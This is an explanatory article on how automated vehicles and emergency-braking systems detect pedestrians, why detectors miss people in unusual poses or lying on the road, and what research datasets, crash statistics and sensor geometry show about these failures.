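# How unusual poses, places and appearances make automated vehicles misread pedestrians

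## How does an automated vehicle find a person, and where can it go wrong?

Automated vehicles, and many ordinary new cars, detect people with software that learned from examples rather than from a written description of what a person looks like. Engineers collect images and laser scans of streets, annotators mark the people, cars and bicycles in them, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its output matches the marks. The examples include thousands of people walking upright over zebra crossings, but may include few who are lying on the road, pushing a bicycle or crossing between junctions. The vehicle may miss such a person, mistake them for something else, or plan around a wrong estimate of where they are going.

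The consequences of such an error depend on who is driving. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a driver-assistance function that brakes when its software computes that a collision is imminent; the human remains the driver. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, with or without a human supervising it. The usual reference for this distinction is *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. AEB doesn't count as driving automation because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. The levels are based on the role that the designers intended, so a prototype robotaxi with an employee behind the wheel still counts as having an automated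 driving system.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the system most people will encounter. In 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, adopted a standard that requires light vehicles to have AEB with pedestrian detection. Fleet Maintenance's *NHTSA finalizes emergency braking rule for cars and light trucks* gave September 2029 as the deadline.

### From sensor data to a box

Suppose a man steps off the kerb 60 metres ahead of a car doing 45 mph, about 20 metres per second. If the car brakes steadily at 7 m/s², which is hard braking but less than most cars can manage on a dry road, it needs 29 metres to stop. Everything that has to happen before the brakes take hold must therefore fit into the other 31 metres, or roughly a second and a half.

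An automated vehicle first needs sensors to detect a person. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published an unusually full account of one vehicle's sensors after an Uber test vehicle's automated driving system failed to brake for a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The vehicle had eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. The lidar reached a little over 100 metres and the radars up to 180. Cars that have only automatic emergency braking usually use a camera, a radar or both.

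The data then go to a detector, a model that returns boxes around the objects it finds. In a camera image, a box is a rectangle; in lidar data, it is a block with length, width, height and heading. Each box has a class label from a short fixed list (Uber's had vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other") and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score ranks boxes, but it can be read as a probability only if someone has calibrated the detector so that, for example, 60 percent of pedestrian boxes scored 0.6 contain a person. Engineers choose a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box below it.

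To measure how good a detector is, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that annotators have drawn by hand. The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and cover 5,000 together, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 15 pixels, it drops to 0.45, below the usual threshold of 0.5 for a match. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) matches each hand-drawn box to at most one detected box and counts every unmatched box as an error. The 15-pixel shift therefore produces two errors, a false alarm and a missed person, even though a driver looking at the screen would say the detector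 had found the person.

### What the threshold trades away

Two numbers summarise these errors, and *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) gives the standard definitions. The miss rate is the share of people actually present whom the detector fails to find. False positives per image is the average number of boxes labelled as people, per image, that match nobody. The threshold ties the two together. Here are invented figures for a detector run on 100 images that contain 50 people:

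| Confidence threshold | People found | People missed | Miss rate | False boxes | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35 | 15 | 30% | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 7 | 14% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 2 | 4% | 90 | 0.9 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 finds thirteen more people but also adds 88 detections where there is no one. The detector still misses the last two people at 0.2, and may miss them at any threshold, because a detector can fail to put a box around someone at all.

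A miss rate means little without the false-positive rate at which it was measured. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* reports the miss rate at 0.1 false positives per image, as a reasonable working point for a real system. Many benchmarks instead use a log-average miss rate, which is the mean of the miss rates at nine false-positive rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image. Both measures average over everyone in the test images, so they can hide a failure to detect people in unusual poses. If one person in fifty is crouching and a detector misses all of them, the overall miss rate rises by at most two percentage points.

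A camera that delivers ten images a second, at 0.9 false positives per image, yields nine phantom people every second. Most will lie off the car's path or vanish in the next image, but braking for the few that remain would mean braking hard on an open road with other drivers close behind. When the Uber vehicle's system computed that it needed emergency braking, it first held the brakes back for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. In the case of the man 60 metres ahead, the car would travel 20 metres in that second, using up about two thirds of the margin.

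The same trade-off appears in Autoware's *Crosswalk*, the documentation of a planning module in a widely used open-source automated driving system. Its developers warn that perception sometimes labels a tree or a pole as a pedestrian, which makes the car stop abruptly. They provide a setting that makes the car ignore any stationary object that newly appears near a crosswalk with a traffic light. Presumably the car would then also ignore a real person standing there whom the detector has only just found.

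### From boxes to brakes

An automated vehicle runs object detection at the same time as several other tasks. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which sensor data go to programs that locate the vehicle, detect objects, find lane markings and separate drivable road from everything else. A fusion step then merges their results.

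Fusion also has to reconcile the sensors with one another. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and another program merges their results. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes such a design for driverless race cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, merges the data earlier. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to detect objects. To settle disagreements, Uber's system ranked some sensors above others and gave more weight to recent observations. If the camera data indicated a pedestrian and the lidar data an unknown object, the ranking helped to determine which label the system used.

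Tracking links detections over time into one object with a position history and a velocity. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which extrapolates the object's last known motion to the present, compares the result with the new detection and corrects the estimate by some fraction of the difference. The history helps because single detections are noisy. A man walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between images taken a tenth of a second apart. If each measured position can be off by 10 centimetres, his speed can hardly be estimated from two images but can be estimated fairly well from ten.

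Path prediction, the estimate of where a tracked object will go next, depends heavily on the class label. Autoware's *map_based_prediction* requires the label as an input. It generally predicts that cars will follow their lane and that people will continue in a straight line. Near a crosswalk, it also predicts a path to the far side for anyone who walks towards the crossing or stops beside it. Uber's system assigned each object a goal based on its label, so an object labelled "vehicle" in a travel lane would normally get a path along that lane. Researchers are still studying how much a prediction model should differ between drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data* (Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) examines this question for each component of a model.

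Next, the planner compares the predicted paths with the car's own. Autoware's crosswalk module computes how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths cross. If the two times are close, the module adds a stop to the car's plan. The car drives on if one of them will clear that point well before the other arrives. In the example, the car is three seconds from the man. If he will also take about three seconds to walk to the point where their paths cross, and a crosswalk is near, the car should stop for him. The planner sends its trajectory to the drive-by-wire system, which sends commands to the steering and brake controllers.

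Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a shorter version of this chain. According to *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020), pedestrian AEB generally uses simple motion models to predict only one to two seconds ahead. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 20 to 40 metres in that time and needs 29 metres to stop. So even when AEB works correctly at this speed, it may only slow the car before it hits the pedestrian.

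### Three different errors

*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, notes that every module in this chain relies on the output of the one before it. A mistake about a person can enter at three places, and the remedies differ.

The vehicle may fail to detect the person. Suppose a courier crouches at the edge of the lane to pick up a parcel. The detector returns a box around him with a score of 0.3, but the threshold is 0.5, so the software drops the box and the planner treats that stretch of road as having no pedestrian. If the detector found him earlier, while he was still standing, tracking can make up for a short gap in detection. Koldaev, an Autoware contributor, added such a memory for people near crosswalks, so that the software still predicts a path from a person's last known position when detection briefly fails. A vehicle may also have a separate check for obstacles.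 The system in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) runs a detector but also builds a grid of free and occupied space directly from lidar returns, which it uses to check for collisions. The crouching courier can show up in that grid as occupied space, but the grid alone does not identify him as a person, so it gives the planner little basis for predicting that he will stand up and walk.

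The system may instead detect the person but give them a wrong or changing label. For example, as a woman pushes a bicycle across the road, her label may switch between vehicle, bicycle and "other", even though the lidar detects her every time. In Uber's system, the prediction step disregarded an object's tracking history each time its label changed, and treated any object labelled "other" as static. A person walking steadily towards the car's lane can therefore appear as a series of new, stationary objects. Lowering the detection threshold would not help, because the system has already detected the person.

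An automated vehicle can also label a pedestrian correctly throughout and still predict the wrong path. Suppose a man is walking along the edge of a road, far from any crosswalk. If the vehicle predicts that he will continue straight, parallel to its own path, it won't anticipate him turning to cross. The vehicle can also make the opposite error and predict that someone will enter the road when they won't. Autoware has mapping rules for fences near crosswalks because, without them, the predicted paths of people moving around a playground behind a fence can disrupt how the car handles the crossing.

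Benchmarks do not clearly separate these cases. A test that scores only the class "pedestrian" counts the woman with the bicycle as missed whenever the system gives her any other label, and a test on single images cannot show whether the system predicted her path wrongly.

This chain of separate steps is now something of a simplification. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) surveys designs that merge detection, tracking and prediction into one network, partly because errors accumulate when separate modules feed into one another. End-to-end designs map raw sensor data directly to a driving path. Tesla replaced its old code with such a design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo (2026) pairs its fast sensor-fusion network with a slower vision-language model, a network trained on both images and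 text, for situations far outside the ordinary training data. All three errors can still occur in these systems, but they are harder to tell apart in a purely end-to-end one because, as Stratil and colleagues note, it may have no explicit list of objects to inspect.

### Accident or design

An incidental feature is anything in a scene that causes a misreading without anyone intending it to, such as a crouch or a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus. An adversarial feature is one that somebody designed or chose to cause the misreading, such as a printed shirt pattern that its maker has tuned over repeated trials until a detector's score for the wearer falls below the threshold.

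Incidental and adversarial features differ in intent but can be physically identical. A reflective strip that a road worker wears for safety is incidental, but the same strip is adversarial if someone wears it because they have learned that it confuses a certain car. The distinction matters mainly for interpreting evidence. The risk from an incidental feature depends on how often it occurs in traffic and how often it then causes an error, so a rare failure may be tolerable. A low average failure rate is much less reassuring when an attacker looks for the failure and repeats it.

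## Are people in unusual poses missed more often, and why?

In tests on recorded images, detectors miss people in unusual poses more often than people who are standing or walking, and the difference can be large. The reasons are less certain. Training images contain few people in unusual poses, detectors seem to rely on legs and an upright outline, and some detectors start from preset boxes shaped like a standing person.

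All the evidence in this section comes from running research detectors and image classifiers on photographs, video frames or computer renderings. None of the studies tested a production AEB system or a driverless car, and none required a vehicle to brake for a person.

### Falling, lying and climbing in an orchard

The most direct measurement comes from farming, where a self-driving tractor may encounter a worker who is on a ladder or has fallen in the mud. For *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues filmed people from a tractor in a Florida orange grove and from a pickup truck in a Pennsylvania apple orchard. Their National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) dataset contains 76,662 labelled images of people, most of them standing, crouching or walking. The team also staged what it called unusual poses: a mannequin falling into the row, a mannequin lying along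 or across it, and people standing on ladders. These poses make up about 6% of the orange-grove images and 17% of the apple-orchard images.

The team trained four detectors on images from both orchards, including unusual poses, and scored each by its average detection rate, where 100 is perfect. This rate is the percentage of people found, averaged over several false-positive rates between 0.001 and 0.1 per image and over IoU thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

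| Detector | Typical poses | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| DetectNet | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| RPN+BF | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| MS-CNN | 59.5 | 19.1 |
| MFC | 62.7 | 41.1 |

RPN+BF then led the Caltech benchmark, a standard test using video from a car driving through Los Angeles. MS-CNN was among the best on another street benchmark, DetectNet was an off-the-shelf detector from NVIDIA, and MFC was the team's own design. When the pose was unusual, RPN+BF and MS-CNN lost about 70 percent of their detection rate, and MFC lost about a third.

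The two groups differ in cover as well as pose. In the orange grove, tall weeds covered parts of the mannequins on the ground, and the falls began among branches at the edge of the trees. But partial cover probably doesn't explain the whole drop. On people who were between 30 and 70 percent visible, RPN+BF scored 31.8, more than twice its score on unusual poses, and MS-CNN scored 40.9. MFC provides weaker evidence because its scores were closer, at 47.2 on partly visible people and 41.1 on unusual poses.

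The table could also understate the difference between upright and non-upright people, because Pezzementi and colleagues count crouching as a typical pose. They give one score for all their unusual poses, so readers can't tell whether a detector does tolerably well with people on ladders and misses nearly everyone on the ground, or the reverse.

### Precarious pedestrians

Huang and Ramanan (2017), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, looked for the same weakness in street scenes. They searched Google Images and Baidu Images for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider", and added some pictures from an existing dataset of human poses. The resulting 951 images, which they called the Precarious Pedestrian dataset, show people tripping, children running in the road, motorcyclists making dangerous moves and people looking at their phones as they cross. Huang and Ramanan drew the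 bounding boxes by hand and kept half of the images for testing.

At 0.1 false positives per image, the best detector trained on Caltech missed 54.5 percent of the people in the test half of the Precarious photographs. Huang and Ramanan's network missed 58.82 percent when they trained it on Caltech, and 42.47 percent when they trained it on computer-generated images and the other half of the photographs. These detectors are now outdated, but the way the two researchers made their training images is still instructive.

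The researchers used a game engine with 20 animated figures, including men, women, cyclists and a skateboarder. Each synthetic image showed four to eight figures in random places against an ordinary photograph. The figures were frozen at a random moment of an animation, such as jumping or running, and sometimes tipped over by as much as 90 degrees. Many of these random scenes looked nothing like the real ones, so to select useful images, the researchers trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell 500 real Precarious images from 1,000 random synthetic ones. They then generated 8,000 more synthetic images and kept those that the discriminator rated most likely to be real. Keeping about 500, as many as there were real training images, worked well. They called these images "adversarial imposters", where "adversarial" refers to fooling the discriminator, not to an attack.

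The detector's training had three steps. Huang and Ramanan trained it on synthetic images without any selection, then on the real and the selected images together, and finally on the real ones alone. They also measured what happens when some of these steps are left out:

| Training images | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 83.49% |
| Real Precarious only | 72.39% |
| Synthetic, then real | 48.45% |
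| Synthetic, then real and selected together | 45.97% |
| All three steps | 42.47% |

The selection accounted for about six points of the gain, most of which came simply from combining synthetic and real images. The network was worse at finding people in unusual situations when trained on a few hundred photographs of such situations (72.39 percent) than when trained on a larger set of ordinary street scenes from Caltech alone (58.82 percent, where lower is better).

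None of these figures isolates the effect of pose. The Precarious images contain more people per picture than Caltech does, and more cyclists and motorcyclists. Pictures from a web search also differ from a car's video in framing and lens, so both the type of photograph and the poses were new to the Caltech-trained detectors. The improved network had an advantage because its real training images came from the same searches as the test images. Someone who walks upright across the road while texting also counts as precarious, and there is no separate miss rate for people who are falling or crouching. These results suggest that training on matching images helped by about 12 points over the best existing detector, with an unknown part of that due to pose.

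The improvement also seems to have had drawbacks. Huang and Ramanan report "lackluster performance" when they ran the final network on Caltech, and suspect that the different sizes and proportions of the boxes caused this. Even on the Precarious images, the boxes fitted loosely, and raising the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the miss rate from 42.47 to 73.70 percent.

### Too few examples

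Training reduces a network's average error over all examples, and a rare pose hardly affects that average. The few examples of the pose may also all show the same person in the same coat.

Zhang, Benenson and colleagues gave an early version of this explanation in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016). They examined 148 people whom a leading detector had missed in the Caltech dataset and sorted them by cause. Small and partly hidden people were the familiar problem, but the detector also gave low scores to cyclists and people seen from the side. They hypothesised that the training images contain too few examples of both, because most people in Caltech walk along the pavement, parallel to the car.

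The orchard data come closer to a test. Pezzementi and colleagues trained their MFC detector on different sets of images and scored each version on the same test set:

| Training images | Typical poses | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| Orange grove only | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| Apple orchard only | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Both orchards | 62.7 | 41.1 |
| Both orchards and Caltech | 60.1 | 38.1 |

The two single-orchard versions are about equally good on typical poses, but the apple version scores nearly three times as high as the orange version on unusual ones. If the training images had the same shares of unusual poses as the whole dataset, the apple version had about 2,600 examples of them and the orange version about 1,300, even though the orange grove supplied more images overall. Adding street images from Caltech didn't help, presumably because hardly anyone in them is lying down or on a ladder.

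However, by the same arithmetic, roughly two thirds of the unusual poses in the test set come from the apple orchard, and a detector does better in the orchard where its training images come from. The apple version scored 61.1 on all the apple test images and 41.9 on the orange ones, while the orange version scored 43.4 and 52.0. If unusual poses had followed that pattern, the apple version would have led by about eight points, but it led by almost 25. So the shortage of examples probably matters a lot, although the calculation is rough and the two orchards also differ in how much the weeds cover.

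### Legs and outline

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) helps test whether rarity alone explains why detectors miss some poses, because it reports both how common each pose is and how often detectors miss it. If rarity alone explained the misses, the rarest poses would always be the hardest to detect. The researchers used EuroCity Persons Dense Pose, a set of images recorded from a car in 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 joints on each of 194,909 pedestrians and notes which joints are hidden. From the joint positions, the researchers computed whether each person's legs were straight and close together and whether an elbow was bent. The annotations also gave the direction the person faced. The researchers tested eight detectors, five built for pedestrians and three versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector.

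These are the average gaps between groups at a confidence threshold of 0.25, where the eight detectors missed 22.5 percent of all people:

| Group with the higher miss rate | Compared with | Gap in percentage points | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and close together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 | 0.16 |
| Both elbows fairly straight | An elbow bent by 90° or more | 4.9 | 0.12 |
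| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| Seen from the front | Seen from behind | 3.3 | 0.09 |
| Left ankle hidden | Left ankle visible | 22.7 | 0.55 |
| Nose hidden | Nose visible | 4.2 | 0.11 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.01. With nearly 200,000 people that means little, since even a trivial gap will pass the test. This is why the researchers also computed Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference between two proportions:

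h = 2 (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates of the two groups. The miss rate is about 27 percent for people with straight legs together and 20 percent for everyone else, which gives an h of 0.16. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. On average, then, the effects of legs, elbows and orientation are below the threshold for small, while a hidden ankle has a medium effect. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe anything from 0.2 upwards as medium to high.

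The gaps varied widely between detectors. The leg gap was 2.9 points for F2DNet, one of the pedestrian detectors, and 12.1 points for YOLOv12-X, which missed about 26 percent of the people with their legs together and 14 percent of the rest. Further training on pedestrian images cut the leg gap of the smaller YOLOv12-S from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a threshold of 0.75. Detectors with low miss rates overall also tended to have small gaps. Distance doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because when the researchers left out everyone less than 110 pixels tall, the gaps stayed in the same direction and the leg gap barely changed.

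These are ordinary poses. Someone standing with their legs together is probably waiting at the kerb, and someone seen from the side is often crossing. The study has no group for people who crouch, kneel or lie down, and its rule for legs would classify a crouching person as walking because their knees are bent. It therefore shows that even modest changes of posture shift the miss rate, but not how often detectors miss people who aren't upright.

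Rarity only partly explains these shifts. People with their legs together are the minority, at 39 percent, but straight arms are three times as common as bent ones, and detectors still miss people with straight arms more often. Backs are the least common view and the easiest to detect. Appearance itself must also matter, possibly because a person with straight legs and arms looks rather like a post. When Zhang and colleagues sorted their Caltech detector's false alarms, those on empty background were mostly vertical structures, along with leaves and traffic lights. A network that has learned to reject posts could also reject some people who stand still, but neither study tested this.

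Detectors missed people more often when a joint was hidden. Averaged over the joints in each region, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points for the lower body, 12.2 for the upper body and only 4.7 for the head. The larger rise for the lower body may partly reflect how much of the person was hidden, because joints are seldom hidden one at a time. Someone whose ankles are hidden is often standing behind a parked car, with their knees and perhaps their hips hidden as well, while a hidden nose may only mean that the person has turned away. To test whether detectors rely more on the legs than the head, researchers would have to cover equal areas of each on the same people and run the detectors again.

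If detectors do depend on legs, kneeling and sitting people should be hard to detect, because their legs are folded or foreshortened even when nothing blocks the view.

### Boxes of the wrong shape

Many detectors lay a dense grid of preset boxes, called anchors, over the image, score each one, and then adjust the position and size of the promising ones. When Pezzementi and colleagues prepared MFC for the Caltech benchmark, they used nine preset boxes of different sizes, all with a width-to-height ratio of 0.41, as in RPN+BF. That ratio suits a standing person but not someone lying across the road, whose box might be 170 pixels wide and 50 high.

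An upright preset box with the same area, 8,500 square pixels, is about 59 pixels wide and 144 high. If both boxes have the same centre, they overlap in a region 59 pixels wide and 50 high:

overlap = 59 × 50 = 2,950

area covered together = 8,500 + 8,500 − 2,950 = 14,050

IoU = 2,950 / 14,050 ≈ 0.21

Making the box larger or smaller without changing its proportions does not help, so such a detector starts at 0.21 at best, far below the usual threshold of 0.5.

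The poor overlap causes problems during training. A preset box counts as an example of a person only if it overlaps a hand-drawn box well enough, and in the Caltech version of MFC the threshold was an IoU of 0.5. Every preset box on the lying person would then count as background, and training would push the network towards a low score for that patch of the image. Adding more pictures of lying people would make this worse, because each would count as another example of empty road. Thresholds vary between detectors. Huang and Ramanan treated boxes above 0.5 as people and boxes below 0.2 as background, so a box at 0.21 would count as neither. Some training procedures always accept the best-fitting preset box as an example of a person, however poor the fit.

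The network later adjusts the box, but this is of limited help. To fit a lying person, it would have to make the upright box almost three times as wide and about a third as high, and it learned these adjustments mainly from boxes that already fitted fairly well.

This cause doesn't affect every detector. Many use preset boxes of several shapes, and others use none and instead predict how far each edge of the box lies from a given point. Huang and Ramanan's network had nine preset boxes of various sizes and proportions. For the orchards, the NREC team grouped the hand-drawn boxes by shape and took one preset box from each group. Twenty came from typical poses, and the team added five more to cover the unusual ones.

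Having boxes of suitable shapes is also not enough to detect unusual poses well. In the orchard test, RPN+BF had the same 25 preset shapes as MFC but scored 14.0 on unusual poses, against MFC's 41.1. Pezzementi and colleagues think this is because MFC learns a separate template for each shape, while other approaches fit one detector to all poses at the expense of rare ones. MFC also uses much more of the image around each person, which could also explain the difference.

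### Familiar objects in strange poses

Image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without drawing a box, have similar trouble with buses, fire trucks and violins. Neither preset boxes nor legs can explain the trouble in those cases.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects that appear in traffic, 20 of them vehicles, at random positions and angles. They ran the images through Inception-v3, a well-known classifier trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifier correctly named 83 percent of the renderings in ordinary views, but in random poses it was right only 3.09 percent of the time for the median object. The 3.09 percent figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also varied the distance, and the classifier did best on objects close to the virtual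 camera.

In a second experiment, which is more informative about angles, the researchers started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one thing at a time. Tilting an object forwards or backwards to a random angle led to an error 83 percent of the time, rolling it sideways 81 percent, and turning it about its vertical axis 69 percent. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the axis. People on a pavement mostly differ from one another by a turn about the vertical axis, which caused errors least often, whereas falling over is a tilt or a roll.

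Alcorn and colleagues also tested YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different set of photographs, on poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. YOLOv3 misclassified 75.5 percent of them. They attribute the errors partly to the training photographs, because people tend to photograph things from pleasing and familiar angles.

More training on strange poses fixed the problem only for the objects in the training set. Another classifier, AlexNet, initially misnamed more than 99 percent of the random poses. After training on renderings of the 30 objects, its error rate fell to 6.7 percent on those objects but was still 89.2 percent on seven other objects from the same categories. Learning what one school bus looks like upside down did little to help AlexNet recognize another. Training on Huang and Ramanan's 20 animated figures did help with real people, perhaps because it finished on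 real photographs. Synthetic fallen pedestrians would probably need many different bodies and clothes to make up for the missing training data.

People can recognize rotated objects that vision networks often misidentify. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 24 volunteers 3D models of everyday objects on a plain background and had them choose between two names for each. With unlimited time, the volunteers were right 98.9 percent of the time on rotated objects, about the same as on upright ones. Five leading vision networks fell from 99.6 percent on upright objects to 67.1 percent on rotated ones, in a test where guessing yields 50 percent.

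Nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had misidentified, which biases the test against networks. This selection explains only part of the gap between the networks and the volunteers. On the rotated images that EfficientNet had identified correctly, the five networks averaged 80.0 percent, while the volunteers were still nearly perfect.

However, the volunteers needed time. When the image stayed on the screen for only 40 milliseconds, they correctly identified 69.8 percent of the rotated objects, hardly better than the networks. At 150 milliseconds, they reached 88.4 percent. Without a limit, they took two seconds on average, including the time to read the names and press a key. A human driver may also be slow to recognise a shape on the road as a person, and a car at 45 mph covers 40 metres in two seconds.

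Humans with little time to look made different mistakes from the networks. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, for example, probably because its legs look like matches. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that networks depend on details and humans on overall structure. This seems to conflict with the idea that pedestrian detectors depend on an upright outline. Both could be true, since a pair of legs is itself a detail, and a detector that has to find only people may learn differently from a classifier with a thousand categories. The researchers note that separating the effects of detail and structure would take an experiment that changes an object's texture but not its structure.

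They also summarise earlier tests by Abbas and Deny, which found that networks do worst when an object is turned 90 degrees from its usual position, in any direction. A person lying down is turned 90 degrees from standing. In those tests, networks trained on rotated copies of photographs were good at recognising objects rotated within the plane of the picture, but still poor at recognising objects rotated in other ways. Someone lying across the road looks roughly like a standing person rotated in that plane, so this training might help networks detect them. It would help less with someone lying with their feet towards the car, whose body appears foreshortened behind the soles of their shoes.

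Vision-language models did better on the whole, but their accuracy varied widely. On the rotated objects, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 96.6 percent, about as good as the volunteers. GPT-4o scored 84.8 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5 percent and Claude 3 Opus 45.8 percent, which is worse than guessing. These models were given two names to choose from, which a car's detector is not. Ollikka and colleagues think this choice may help the models, as it may help humans, because they can check the image again against both names.

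Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may well score close to perfect, since two models from 2024 already did, but the existing tests of newer models measure whether they recognise the rotation, not the object. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models can tell how far a photograph has been rotated. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always recognised upright photographs as upright and were right on more than 70 percent of upside-down ones. Quarter turns were harder. Prompt changes that raised Gemini models' accuracy on one quarter turn lowered it on the opposite one, which suggests that the models were guessing between the two.

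*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models on whether and how an object had rotated. The models detected rotation with 87.8 percent accuracy on average but were poor at estimating its size. Their internal activations contained some of the missing information, since a simple classifier using them did much better on one of the tasks than the models' own answers. For a car, though, the angle matters less than the label, because a planner can stop for a woman on the road without estimating how far she has tipped over, as long as the detector has labelled her a person.

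## What happens when someone is lying or sitting on the road?

Few of the pedestrians whom vehicles hit are lying on the road, but those few die far more often than the rest. The clearest figures come from Japan, where the police have recorded "lying on the road" as a separate category since 2012. Hitosugi, Kagesawa and colleagues (2020), in *Hit-and-runs more common with pedestrians lying on the road*, analysed the national records for 2012 to 2016:

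| | Lying on the road | All other pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Killed or injured | 1,827 | 284,556 |
| Killed | 602 | 6,654 |
| Share who died | 33.0% | 2.3% |
| Share of deaths in which the driver fled | 27.1% | 5.5% |

People lying on the road were 0.6 percent of the casualties but 8.3 percent of the deaths. These figures come from police records, not tests of any automated system, and include only deaths within 24 hours of the crash.

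Hitosugi and colleagues attribute the higher death rate to the way a car strikes a body on the ground, because collision speeds looked similar in both groups. However, they compared speeds separately among the killed, the severely injured and the mildly injured, which hides an overall difference between the groups. Recombining their percentages suggests that vehicles hit about 44 percent of the people lying on the road at 30 km/h or more, but only about 15 percent of the others, possibly because drivers brake later, or not at all, for someone on the ground. Being run over is also deadlier at similar speeds, since below 30 km/h about 15 percent of those lying on the road died, against less than 1 percent of the others.

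Koh, Hitosugi and colleagues (2021) used the same database, with two more years of data, in *Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road*. More than 80 percent of their 2,452 cases happened at night, mostly in rural areas and within a kilometre of the victim's home.

Many people involved in crashes while lying on the road had been drinking. The National Police Agency's *路上横臥者が関与した交通事故件数* ("Traffic accidents involving people lying on the road") lists 1,124 such crashes from 2012 to 2014. The police established that the person lying down had been drinking in 72 percent of the crashes at night and 13 percent of those during the day.

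Others are on the ground because of an earlier collision. *Case analysis and finite element analysis of adult head skull fractures* examines 41 people run over by vehicles. Fifteen were motorcyclists or cyclists who had already been in a collision. In eleven cases, a large or medium-sized vehicle knocked someone down while turning and then ran over them. A driverless car can face the same situation, as with the woman trapped under a Cruise car in San Francisco in 2023.

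There are no comparable figures for people sitting on the road. The Japanese records have categories for walking, crossing, playing, working, standing and lying, so anyone sitting presumably counts as "others".

### What each sensor picks up

Much of the difficulty comes from geometry. The table below gives rough sizes for an adult 30 metres ahead on a flat road. The figures are for a camera 1.4 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a roof-mounted lidar with scan lines 0.4 degrees apart.

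| Posture | Size in the camera image (width × height) | Lidar scan lines that hit the body |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 17 × 57 pixels | 8 |
| Sitting upright | 17 × 30 pixels | 4 |
| Lying across the road | 57 × 9 pixels | 1 or 2 |
| Lying with feet towards the car | 17 × 10 pixels | 1 or 2 |

In a camera image, someone lying with their feet towards the car takes up about a sixth of the area of someone standing. They appear as a low, wide patch that could also be a bag, a blanket or a shadow. On a flat road, anyone standing who is taller than the camera's mounting height reaches above the horizon in the image, however far away they are, while a person on the ground is surrounded by asphalt. A detector may well learn to associate people with crossing the horizon, but confirming this would take a separate experiment.

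At night, an ordinary camera also depends on the headlights. A Fukuoka Prefectural Police leaflet for drivers, *路上寝込みの交通死亡事故５件発生！* ("Five fatal crashes involving people asleep on the road!"), gives the reach of low beams as about 40 metres and the stopping distance from 60 km/h as about 44 metres. So a driver using low beams at that speed can brake as soon as they see the person and still hit them.

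Lidar works in the dark, but the few points from a body on the ground are easy to lose. Some lidar software first deletes the points that belong to the road and treats the rest as obstacles. A simple method fits a flat surface to the scan and deletes everything within, say, 20 centimetres of it. A chest 25 centimetres high would barely clear that margin, and the filter would delete the arms and legs. A half-degree error in the surface's tilt shifts it by 26 centimetres at 30 metres, which could delete the whole body. A backup grid of occupied space that relies on the same filtered data would then miss the person too.

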